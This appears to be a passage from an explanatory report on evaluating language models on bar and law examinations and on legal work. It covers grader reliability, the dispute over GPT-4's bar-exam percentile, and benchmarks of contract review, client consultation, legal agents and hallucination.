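Human marks are also an imperfect standard. On the German practice scripts, the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 6.47 points, more than a third of the scale. Those graders had no scheme for awarding points.

Nagl also cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, meaning that roughly 58 per cent of the variation in the marks reflected differences between the essays and the rest came from the grader. If marks typically vary by 10 points around the average, one professor's mark would typically be off by about 6.5 points (10 × √0.42).

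Averaging several graders helps because their errors partly cancel out. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.58, the average of two graders has a reliability of 0.73, that of five 0.87 and that of 17 0.96, which matches the study's figure for the professors' average. An LLM judge may therefore agree closely with a large panel because the panel's average is a more reliable standard, not because the judge is better than a professor.

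### What rubrics fix and what they miss

Graders who have a rubric written for a particular question know what to look for, such as the unchecked bottle. In another German practice examination that Nagl reviews, the spread between human graders was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one. Marking schemes often help language models too. When GPT-5 received a sample solution and marking scheme for German student scripts, its agreement with human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with human graders.

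Grading with a rubric can also miss an error serious enough to fail the whole answer. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an LLM judge scored three model-written draft judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The official committee had given the same drafts between 8 and 37 points and failed all three.

A legal question may have more than one defensible answer, and a rubric based on one solution can penalise the others. Suppose a rubric gives four points for deciding whether a contract exists and six for deciding whether the seller breached it. A candidate who gives good reasons for finding no contract has no breach to discuss and can earn only four of the ten points. Marking that candidate out of four instead would give full marks to a shorter answer. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to decide in advance how to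 compare the two solutions.

Errors that follow from earlier errors cause a similar problem. In the pharmacy case, a candidate might wrongly decide that the pharmacist had no duty to provide the medication. It could then follow that his refusal was not an unlawful attack on the patient, and that the man who hit him was not lawfully defending anyone. A rubric based on the official solution would deduct marks for both conclusions. German examination law forbids counting the same error twice, so the second conclusion should be judged by whether it follows from the first. The Greek instruction against deducting twice does not solve this, because it concerns overlap between the three marks, not errors that lead to others.

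Nagl found no study up to October 2026 that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives or consequential errors. Such graders may misgrade alternatives. In BenGER, a German benchmark that Nagl helped to build, the LLM judge disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution. If stronger models find more of these alternatives, such a judge would understate their lead.

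### Newer models and small differences

The Japanese and Greek results cover no models released after the first half of 2025. More recent evidence comes from other written tests. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 Chinese examination and consultation questions, with about 19 expert-written criteria for each. It tested 18 recent models and still describes the questions as challenging. Scale AI's ranking on written legal tasks also uses rubrics, but not examination questions. Muse Spark 1.3 is first with 61.2 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55.3 per cent, although it missed only one question on the 2024 Japanese multiple-choice paper in Shin's test. The two tests measure different things, but the written tasks clearly leave more room to distinguish strong models.

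The graders may not be able to reliably separate models with close scores. According to Nagl, the LLM judge's ranking of models on 50 *LexRubric* questions had a correlation of 0.80 (Kendall's tau) with the experts' ranking, which means the judge put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as the experts. The pairs it reversed are most likely to be models with similar scores. In Scale AI's ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 has 58.81 ± 0.34 per cent and Muse Wonder 1.0 has 58.57 ± 0.41 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two could change.

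The same caution applies to the Greek results, where Gemini 2.5 Flash led GPT-4.1 by 0.08 points. If the judge's mark for each answer is typically off by one point in either direction, random errors over 310 questions give the difference between two models a margin of error of about 0.16 points, twice that lead. Gemini's lead of 0.69 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far outside that margin. Adding questions would reduce random errors but not a consistent bias, such as the preference for longer answers that Nagl notes LLM judges tend to have. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also marked its own answers and those of GPT-4.1, a model from the same family, and the published Greek scores include no second judge to check for bias towards them.

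Each Japanese average covers only 21 answers, so the 0.6-point difference between o3 with the question alone and Claude with samples is too small to rank them. Claude's 6.6-point lead over o3 when both had the statutes is more substantial, but it also depends on one expert's judgement in each subject. If a second expert marked the same answers, the results would show whether Claude still led and whether civil law was really the models' worst subject.

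## GPT-4 and the US bar examination

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) places this score at about the 90th percentile. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) compared the same score with other groups and put it at the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 45th percentile of people who passed.

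### Three parts and one total

The Uniform Bar Examination takes 12 hours over two days. Missouri and North Dakota gave it first, in February 2011, and 41 US jurisdictions have adopted it, according to Gayle and Acosta (2026). The exam tests general legal principles, not the law of any particular state.

| Part | Task | Time | Points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
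| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 drafting tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

Most MBE questions are case-analysis questions. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reprints one about a man who sues a railway after a train hits his car at an unguarded crossing. The railway wants to show that the train sounded its whistle. A woman who has lived nearby for 15 years did not see the accident, but will testify that the train always whistles when she is at home. The right answer is that she can testify, because her evidence is about the railway's routine practice. Test-takers may be tempted to answer that she cannot, because she knows nothing about the accident itself.

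In the performance test, candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of legal sources from a fictional state. They must write a document, such as a memo, using only those sources, even where they know real law is different.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the examination, adjusts MBE scores for the difficulty of each paper. On one paper, about 60 per cent of answers right was worth about 133 of the 200 points. The written marks are then put on the same scale, so that they have about the same average and spread as the MBE scores:

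scaled written score = MBE average + MBE spread × (raw mark − average raw mark) / spread of raw marks

"Spread" here is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. The formula makes the written score relative to other candidates' scores, so a candidate whose essays are exactly average gets the average MBE score for them, however harsh the graders were.

The multiple-choice and written scores add up to a total out of 400. Generally, no part has a minimum score, so strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and 270 is the most common.

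### GPT-3.5 falls short

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on a practice MBE. They tried seven ways of asking the questions and ran the complete exam 107 times. Having the model rank its three most likely answers worked best, and with the best settings the model got 50.3 per cent right. The average student got 68 per cent, and in many states a candidate needed roughly 58 to 62 per cent and adequate essays to pass.

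The model ranked the right answer among its first two choices 71 per cent of the time and among its first three 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 and 75 per cent for random rankings. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model could pass within 18 months.

They also reported that GPT-3.5 had reached the passing rate in two subjects, evidence (63 per cent) and torts (62 per cent), and had done worst in criminal law (35 per cent). This pattern disappeared on the next practice paper, where the same model averaged 46 per cent in both evidence and torts and 50 per cent in criminal law. The later scores are averages across several prompts, while the earlier ones came from the best prompt. This explains some of the fall in evidence and torts but not the rise in criminal law. With only 25 questions per subject, a score can easily be off by 15 or 20 points.

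### GPT-4 scores 298

The same two researchers and two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company, tested GPT-4. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the MBE questions correctly, and ChatGPT 49.2 per cent. OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for the questions and found none of them.

GPT-4 scored higher than the average student in five of the seven subjects. Its best result was in contracts (88 against 70 per cent). It scored lower than the average student in torts (65 against 71) and constitutional law (69 against 72). Its lead in civil procedure (61 against 59 per cent) amounts to less than one question. The human averages for each subject come from students using the NCBE's practice platform, who may differ from the people who sit the real examination.

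The researchers used the July 2022 questions for the written parts. They gave the model one subquestion at a time and lightly reworded each into a full sentence, because this produced more detailed answers. A human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide the time between its parts.

One performance task concerned a husband who had moved to the fictional state of Franklin and a wife who had not. GPT-4 recognised that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but could not dispose of property outside the state. ChatGPT wrongly said the court could do both. In its weakest essay answers, GPT-4 wrongly distributed the assets of an invalid trust and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how far into the future an owner can control a property.

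Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the answers and gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts.

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| MBE | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI reports a score of 298 for GPT-4, one point more than Katz and colleagues, and 213 for GPT-3.5, which is about the 10th percentile. OpenAI explains in its report how it calculated the percentiles for most of the other examinations, but Martínez found no source there for the bar examination percentiles. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentions a percentile "approaching the 90th" only in a footnote.

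### One score, several percentiles

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the full examination, so the researchers used a chart from Illinois, which ran its own similar examination until 2019. The chart covered the February 2019 sitting, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). Many people who sit the examination in February are retaking it after failing in July.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of first-time candidates and 95% of repeat candidates score below 300.

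- **July sitting:** 80 first-time and 20 repeat candidates. Of these, 48 + 19 = 67 score below 300, so a score of 300 is at the 67th percentile.
- **February sitting:** 40 first-time and 60 repeat candidates. Now 24 + 57 = 81 score below 300, and the same score is at the 81st percentile.
- **First-time candidates who pass:** if 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fail, 70 remain. Thirty of those score below 300, which puts the score at the 43rd percentile.

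The model's answers are identical in all three comparisons.

The February and July sittings differ greatly. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. The median score was about 264 on the February chart that Martínez used and about 282 in July. GPT-4's total falls from about the 90th percentile to the 68th on the July 2018 chart.

July candidates are not all new either. About 23 per cent of them nationally are repeating the examination, and they score 16 points lower on the MBE than first-time candidates. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates alone, Martínez had to estimate their scores, because no full distribution was available. Their average on the MBE was 143.8. He assumed the same average for the written parts, which gives a total of 287.6, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. His published percentiles fit a standard deviation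 of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then

(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

standard deviations above the average, and about 62 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31 per cent of first-time candidates. GPT-4 scored higher than (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45 per cent, of those who remained. The article's abstract instead gives 48 per cent, the figure its table shows for a score of 300.

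| Comparison group | Total (298) | MBE (158) | Written parts (140) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The corrections also lower GPT-3.5's rank from about the 10th percentile to the 2nd among first-time candidates. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is therefore still about 60 percentile points, down from 80.

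The figures for first-time candidates are less certain than the July ones because they combine a national average with the pass rate of one state, New York, whose candidates may be better or worse than average. Moderate errors in these figures would move the total by only a few percentile points, which would not bring it back to the 90th percentile.

The 15th percentile for the written parts is less reliable. Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on those parts, half of the 270 pass mark, on the assumption that they had failed. But someone with 130 on the written parts and 150 on the MBE passes with 280. Martínez acknowledges that the assumption is implausible and expects the errors in the two halves to balance out. However, GPT-4 scored only 140 on the written parts, so leaving these people out lowers its percentile. If candidates' scores on the two halves had a correlation of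 0.7, GPT-4's written score would be at about the 19th percentile of people who passed, still well below the middle.

The appropriate comparison group depends on the claim. The same score can be better than those of most people who sat in February and worse than those of most people who passed. Comparing the score with those of people who passed is closer to a comparison with lawyers, but it measures them before they had practised. Martínez also points out that candidates gain little professionally from scoring above the pass mark. A person who stops revising once 280 seems safe may be able to score higher, so even this comparison does not measure the most that new lawyers can do.

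### The marks for the written answers

Martínez then questioned the score of 140 itself. Official graders use a detailed guide to each question, while Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland. Those answers came from candidates who passed, but Maryland does not say what marks the answers received. An answer that looks about as good as one of them could therefore deserve a 4 or a 5.

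Katz and colleagues were not trained bar graders, and at first they knew which answers came from the model. Official graders first mark a shared set of 30 anonymous essays until they agree on what each mark means. The researchers showed samples to other lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher, but these lawyers had no official guide or training either.

Martínez adds that GPT-4 did poorly on other written examinations. On the writing section of a US graduate admission test, it got the same mark as GPT-3.5. These results are weaker evidence than the problems with the grading, because writing a general essay takes different skills from applying legal rules to facts.

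The conversion of GPT-4's written marks to points is a further problem. Its 140 points match a simple proportion (4.2 / 6 × 200), but real written scores depend on how the other candidates did. Suppose written marks with a standard deviation of 0.6 are scaled to an MBE average of 144 and standard deviation of 18, which are close to the real values. GPT-4's 4.2 would then convert to 153 points if the average raw mark were 3.9, but 135 if it were 4.5. The proportion is reasonable near the pass mark, since a 4 generally counts as passing and converts to 133 points, half of New York's 266. But it cannot place GPT-4 precisely among human candidates, so Martínez's percentiles for the written parts have the same weakness.

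A small change in score can shift a candidate's percentile considerably because many candidates score near the average. Martínez calculates that scoring nine points lower on the written section would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates, and would put it below the 5th among people who passed.

### The reply and what remains of the claim

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. The objection to the February group still applies, because Martínez's July chart is also from before the pandemic, and switching from the February chart to the July chart is enough to lower the percentile by about 22 points.

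Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result, running the same questions 50 times and getting an average of 75.6 per cent, almost exactly the original figure. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made no clear difference.

The prompt mattered much more. With only the instruction "Please answer the following question", GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right. With several solved examples and the best format, it got 79.5 per cent. Martínez converts these scores to about 150 and 164 points, or the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. A comparison with human candidates, who all get the same instructions, therefore has to specify the model's prompt as well as the group of candidates.

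The claim that GPT-4 passed also holds if its written marks are roughly right. With 157 points on the MBE, it needed 116 on the written parts to pass even in Arizona, an average of about 3.5 out of 6. The graders would have had to mark its answers too high by an average of 0.7 to change that result. But if GPT-4 had done only as well as ChatGPT on the written parts, it would have scored 254 points and failed in every state.

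Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading, and they published all the answers so that readers could judge for themselves. An official grader could still mark those answers blind, mixed with examinees' answers from July 2022. That would settle more of the dispute than another percentile estimate.

### Newer models on US questions

Small models have since caught up with GPT-3.5's multiple-choice score. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, on practice questions from each of the seven subjects. They tested it on the same 200 questions as Katz and colleagues, using many combinations of prompt and settings. The median score rose from 45 per cent without this training to 54 per cent after training on 20 questions per subject.

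Some of that gain came from learning the answer format. Before training, the researchers' program could not read about 30 per cent of the model's replies. After training on 20 questions per subject, it failed on fewer than 5 per cent. The best of many runs scored 67 per cent, almost equal to the human average of 67.5, but the typical score is a better guide to how the model would do on a new exam.

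Larger models have also improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 16 points higher on MMLU's bar-style law questions in Molfetta and colleagues' test than GPT-4 had in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's, though the two teams used different set-ups. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind today's best models, so GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The choice of comparison group matters less at the top of the scale. In Martínez's table, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile of February candidates but only the 48th of people who passed. A score of 340 is above the 99th percentile in February and at the 90th among people who passed. A model that scored 340 would be near the top of any of these groups, and the remaining doubt would be about its written marks.

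### The NextGen examination

The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, first held in July 2026, is replacing the examination that GPT-4 took, which will end by July 2028 (National Jurist, *NextGen Bar Exam*). Candidates take the new examination entirely on a computer, and it has no stand-alone essays and relies less on memorised law (Themis Bar Review, *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here*).

Questions combine legal knowledge with practical skills. The NCBE lists seven skills: legal research, legal writing, issue spotting and analysis, investigation and evaluation, client counselling, negotiation and dispute resolution, and managing client relationships. Professional ethics is tested alongside other topics, and family law will be added in July 2028, according to National Law Review's *New Bar Exam Reflects Demands of Increasingly Complex Legal Industry*.

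A language model such as GPT-4 has been trained on far more law than any candidate has read, and this advantage shrinks when an examination supplies more of the law instead of testing memory of it. Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively took a closed-book examination with the book open, because it had learned from so much text. This overstates the advantage, since a model cannot look anything up in its training data and often misremembers it. The old performance test already supplied the law, and GPT-4's raw mark on it was the same as on the essays.

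GPT-4's score of 298 cannot be carried over to the NextGen examination, which has different tasks and a new pass mark in each state. A model's NextGen score will also need a new comparison group, and the first candidates are a poor choice. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people completed the July examination. They came from ten jurisdictions, including Guam and Palau but not New York or California. Another 647 people in Washington could not take it because of a fault at the venue. Thirteen more jurisdictions will join in July 2027, which will give researchers a broader group. The examination is still held twice a year, so its February sittings will again attract people who failed in July.

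## From examination scores to legal work

Bar examinations are meant to identify people who are ready to practise law, so one way to test the scores is to compare them with how well those people later work. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) did this in Nevada, matching recently admitted lawyers' bar results with ratings of their effectiveness from supervisors, peers and judges. Neither the multiple-choice nor the essay scores had much relationship with the ratings.

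The Nevada result is better evidence against using scores to rank people who have already passed than against the examination itself, because nobody can rate the legal work of people who failed. Suppose the correlation between scores and effectiveness is 0.4 among all candidates, and the lowest 31 per cent fail. Among those who pass, the correlation falls to about 0.29. Ratings are also imprecise. If only half of their variation reflects real differences between lawyers, the measured correlation would be about 0.21 (0.29 × √0.5). A moderately useful examination could therefore look almost useless in a study of licensed lawyers.

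For *Building a Better Bar* (2020), Merritt and Cornett held 50 focus groups on legal practice with new lawyers and supervisors, and derived twelve "building blocks" of minimum competence. Bar examinations test some of these, such as identifying legal issues and interpreting legal materials, but test others poorly or not at all, including dealing with clients, managing a workload and seeing the whole of a client's problem. Merritt and Cornett recommended supervised client work for every candidate and open-book format for any remaining written examinations. Because focus groups record what lawyers believe they need, they can reveal gaps in an examination but can't measure how much harm those gaps do.

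### Why a model's score supports less

A model has neither the law degree nor the supervised practice that people who pass usually have, and it may also lack ordinary abilities that examiners don't test because human candidates already have them. For example, a person who can analyse a contract can almost always hold a conversation, notice that a page is missing and remember what the client wanted last week.

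*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in simulated Chinese legal settings, from answering legal questions to presiding over a trial, with GPT-4o playing the other people involved. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on yes/no legal questions, 72.5 per cent. As the judge in criminal trials, however, it named the right crime only 1.4 per cent of the time, because it hardly ever got through the proceedings. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, scored 67.1 per cent on the questions and 76.8 per cent on naming the crime. A person who knew slightly more law than a colleague would be able to finish a hearing that the colleague could run. Newer models probably handle such conversations better.

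Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that tests designed for people lack construct validity when researchers give them to language models. The construct a bar examination is meant to measure is roughly whether someone is prepared to serve clients. Using a score to measure this assumes that the candidate can apply the tested skills to other tasks. The examination gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subjects, where language models are especially strong, and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard way. Models have also been trained on so many similar questions that shallow reasoning may be enough to answer a new one.

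The point about shallow reasoning is weaker now. Systems have correctly answered all or nearly all of the questions on Korean and Japanese exam papers from 2026, which is hard to explain by a loose resemblance to old questions. The point about weighting still holds, because even a perfect score is not evidence that a model can interview a client.

The best reply is that examinations test some of the knowledge and skills that lawyers need. An adviser who does not know that a claim expires after three years can ruin a case, however well she listens. On this view, a pass is necessary but not sufficient for competence, so a low score is more informative than a high one. This reasoning is sound for people but needs qualifying for models, because a model that scores poorly closed-book may do well once it can search the law.

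According to Kapoor and colleagues, a task is easy to grade when it has a clear right answer and the model receives all the relevant information. A court filing often meets neither condition, since lawyers can reasonably disagree about strategy and important facts may be missing. The tasks that would change the profession most are therefore among the hardest to evaluate.

### Contract review and drafting

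Shin tested the same systems on the Japanese examination and on contract work, so the two can be compared. The contract tasks draw on twelve model contracts that the Japanese government publishes with an official commentary. In the review task, the language model acts as a start-up's lawyer and has to identify the risks in one clause, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 checks the answer against three to six points taken from the commentary. In the drafting task, the language model writes a whole contract from a term sheet, which is a table of the agreed terms, and Claude checks whether the contract implements each row.

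Claude Opus 5.5, which missed at most two questions on the 2026 examination, covered 47.5 per cent of the checklist points in review and scored 97.8 per cent in drafting. The review figure is based on 93 clauses and the drafting figure on only six contracts.

Much of this gap may come from what the model is told. A term sheet lists almost everything the grader will look for. In review, the model can't see the checklist and has to raise the points made in the commentary. If a clause deserves eight comments and the commentary contains four of them, a good lawyer who raises five of the eight would cover, on average, only 62.5 per cent of the checklist despite making no mistakes.

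One item concerns a trademark licence clause that requires the licensee to get consent before using the mark on similar goods. The first checklist point is that anyone can ask for the registration to be cancelled if the licensee misuses the mark. The second is that this is why the clause requires consent, and the third is that the clause bans conduct that damages the brand. The first point is a serious risk that the owner would want to know about, but the other two explain protections the owner already has, so a lawyer asked about risks could reasonably leave them out. Claude covered all three, while Shin's own model, XLaw-JP, missed the first two and instead flagged missing royalties and an unclear scope.

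The checklist probably lowers all the scores, but Claude's may be raised by its role in the test, since it condensed the commentary into the checklist and graded all the answers, including its own. Shin gives no score for human lawyers, so 47.5 per cent could be below, at or above the professional standard. To find out, practising lawyers would have to review the same clauses.

The next table lists the systems in the order of their 2026 examination marks.

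| System | Contract review (%) | Drafting (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5 | 97.8 |
| XLaw-JP, with contract training | 24.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.8 | 79.4 |
| LLM-jp-4.1 33B | 16.9 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-Swallow 32B | 17.3 | 69.2 |

The systems rank in the same order on drafting as on the examination, and in almost the same order on review, so the examination did help to predict which systems would do better at contract work. Extra training raised XLaw-JP's examination marks, but there is no sign that the gain carried over to contract work. Its contract review score fell from 24.0 to 22.0 per cent and its drafting score from 81.6 to 76.9, although the training included 91 contract reviews. These falls could be chance. An examination score may therefore be a better guide to legal work when nobody has trained the model for the examination.

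### Getting the facts from a client

Examination questions supply the facts, but clients leave some out, sometimes on purpose, and may describe what happened in misleading legal terms. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who say they were "defrauded" when the offence was illegal fundraising.

Their benchmark has 60 client consultations, 750 case analyses and 40 drafting tasks, all based on Chinese legal practice. In the consultations, legal experts removed facts that could change the outcome, and the rubric gives credit for asking about them. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro graded 24 models, including itself. Its consultation grades had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human experts. The table gives the share of rubric points that six of the models earned.

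| Model | Consultation (%) | Case analysis (%) | Claimant's documents (%) | Defendant's documents (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.8 | 67.2 | 49.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.2 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 41.7 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 27.8 | 62.9 | 46.7 | 49.2 |

GPT-5 and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 scored the same on case analysis, the task closest to an examination question, but were 51 points apart on consultation. The case-analysis scores alone would have made them look equally good. Ernie may have responded in the wrong role, giving advice instead of asking questions. That would be easier to fix than a lack of legal understanding, but the client would still get advice based on incomplete facts.

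GPT-5.2 had the highest consultation score, 79.6 per cent, and Shi and colleagues also rank it first overall. The overall ranking is doubtful because GPT-5.2's published drafting average is 68.6, but its scores for claimants' and defendants' documents average 60.8. With the lower figure, its overall score would fall from 69.7 to 67.3, just below GPT-5's 67.8.

Jia and colleagues ran simulations in which the model could talk to the client over several turns. In one setting, the client worked through a list of legal questions. In another, the client had a particular problem and the model had to ask for the details. All 17 models did worse in the second setting. GPT-4o's scores fell from 69.7 to 55.9 per cent on yes/no questions and from 62.7 to 45.1 on open ones.

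Some of the fall may come from harder legal questions, because the two settings used different cases. Giving the models a complete statement of the facts in the second setting would show how much they lost by failing to ask for them. A model could also lose marks because its simulated client behaved inconsistently. Human raters gave the simulated people about 75 out of 100 for staying in character, while GPT-4o, which played them, gave them 90 or more.

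### Missing and conflicting documents

Examiners also decide which facts are true. If a question states that the fisherman knew about the planned theft, candidates can treat that as fact. In practice, a lawyer may have one witness who says he knew, another who denies it and a message that could mean either. Shi and colleagues found weaknesses in handling evidence in all six models whose consultation errors they examined, but did not include the frequency of these weaknesses in their main results.

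The legal AI company Harvey has built a test around large collections of documents. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. Each begins with an instruction, about 50 words on average, like one a partner would give a junior lawyer. The model works as an agent, meaning it can open files, search them and write documents over many steps.

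One task concerns the purchase of a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find every contract term that takes effect when the company changes owner. The files include eight important contracts and other papers that may be irrelevant. One licence stops being exclusive after the sale, and the contracts define a change of control inconsistently. The agent has to reconcile the definitions, estimate the financial exposure and write a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues hidden in the files.

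An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that lists eight of ten risks is not 80 per cent useful, because a missing risk could change the price or come to light after the sale. In their *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1 per cent of tasks.

Scores have risen since May. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), published in October, Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.1 per cent of 120 private tasks and met 96.3 per cent of the individual criteria. Harvey's public tasks average about 60 criteria. If the private ones are similar, Gemini missed an average of about two criteria per task. If those misses had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 10 per cent of tasks (0.963⁶⁰), so the misses must have been concentrated in some tasks.

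Claude Opus 5.5 completed 9.2 per cent of the tasks in Harvey's test and came 21st of 33 models. It scored 171 of 175 on the Japanese paper, but much of the difference comes from the marking. A model fails a whole Harvey task if it misses one criterion, whereas a wrong answer on the Japanese paper loses about 1 per cent of the marks. Claude would have failed the Japanese paper in both 2024 and 2026 if the examiners had required a perfect score. The two tests also cover different law, and Harvey's requires the model to handle Word files and spreadsheets.

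Strict marking also increases the effect of errors in the test. Before the October run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. If each was in a different task, 14 per cent of the tasks in the earlier set were impossible to complete. The leaderboards include no human lawyers, so it is unclear how often a good junior lawyer would meet all 57 criteria in the software case. A partner normally corrects a junior's draft, and a draft with two omissions can still save time. But the partner does not know what is missing and may have to reread the contracts to find out.

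A document can contain every required point and also something false, so checking for missing points is not enough. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* compares each document with the source files. It gives no credit for a task with a material hallucination, which is an invention that would mislead the reader on an important point. The models in the table ran at their highest effort settings.

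| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8 | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0 | 93.8 | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1 | 95.5 | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 |

Of these five models, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but averaged more than one material hallucination per task. OpenAI's Astra for Law met slightly fewer criteria but almost never misled the reader. A lawyer would have good reason to prefer Astra, but a rubric that only rewards correct points would rank Muse Spark higher. These scores are not comparable with those of Vals AI, which used different judges and did not check for material hallucinations.

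An agent's working method also seems to affect its results. Grupen and colleagues found that agents which checked and revised a draft completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, a large difference when the best model completed only 7.1 per cent. Better models may revise more often, so the figure does not prove that revising caused the improvement. Multiple-choice examinations give no credit for checking a draft, although a careful candidate will check an answer.

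### Current law

An examination tests the law as it stands at a known date, but a lawyer has to check which version applies to the client. Shi and colleagues examined the case-analysis errors of six models and found that five had cited old or repealed statutes.

The models also scored much worse on identifying statutes than on reaching conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5, which did best on statutes, earned 53.6 per cent of the points for them and 69.8 per cent for its conclusions. GPT-4o earned 15.8 and 54.8 per cent respectively. As in the Taiwanese audit, a right result often did not mean that the model had identified the right law. A legal search tool could correct many of these citations, so the figures are weaker evidence about products that include one.

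One case involves a couple who divorced on paper so they could buy a flat and keep their public housing. They went on living together, won a lottery and then disagreed about the money. A model got 10 out of 10 for correctly concluding that each owned half, but only 5 out of 20 for the statutes because it left out the provision on dividing jointly owned property. An LLM judge gave the whole answer 76.5 out of 80 without the rubric and 49 with it. A lawyer who relied on the higher score might take the answer to court without the provision that supports it.

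### Declining and duties to the client

An examination candidate usually cannot answer a question by refusing to write the document, but a lawyer sometimes should refuse, for instance when the client has no right to sue or has chosen the wrong court. Shi and colleagues put such mistakes into some of their drafting tasks and found that models often wrote what the client wanted without raising the problem. They call this "blind compliance".

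They use it to explain why models did worse on claimants' documents than on defendants'. GPT-5, for example, scored 61.1 and 76.0 per cent respectively. The explanation is plausible, because the claimant's lawyer has to decide whether there is a case to bring. But there were only 40 drafting tasks and the two groups used different cases, so the claimants' cases may have been harder. A better test would use pairs of cases that differ only in whether the client has the right to sue, and count how often a model objects in each.

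Declining also involves referring the person to someone who can help. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a test of this by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures. The 23 models tested met 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria for directing people to local services, and did better at explaining the law. A tenant who understands eviction rules but does not know where to find free legal help before the hearing may still lose the home.

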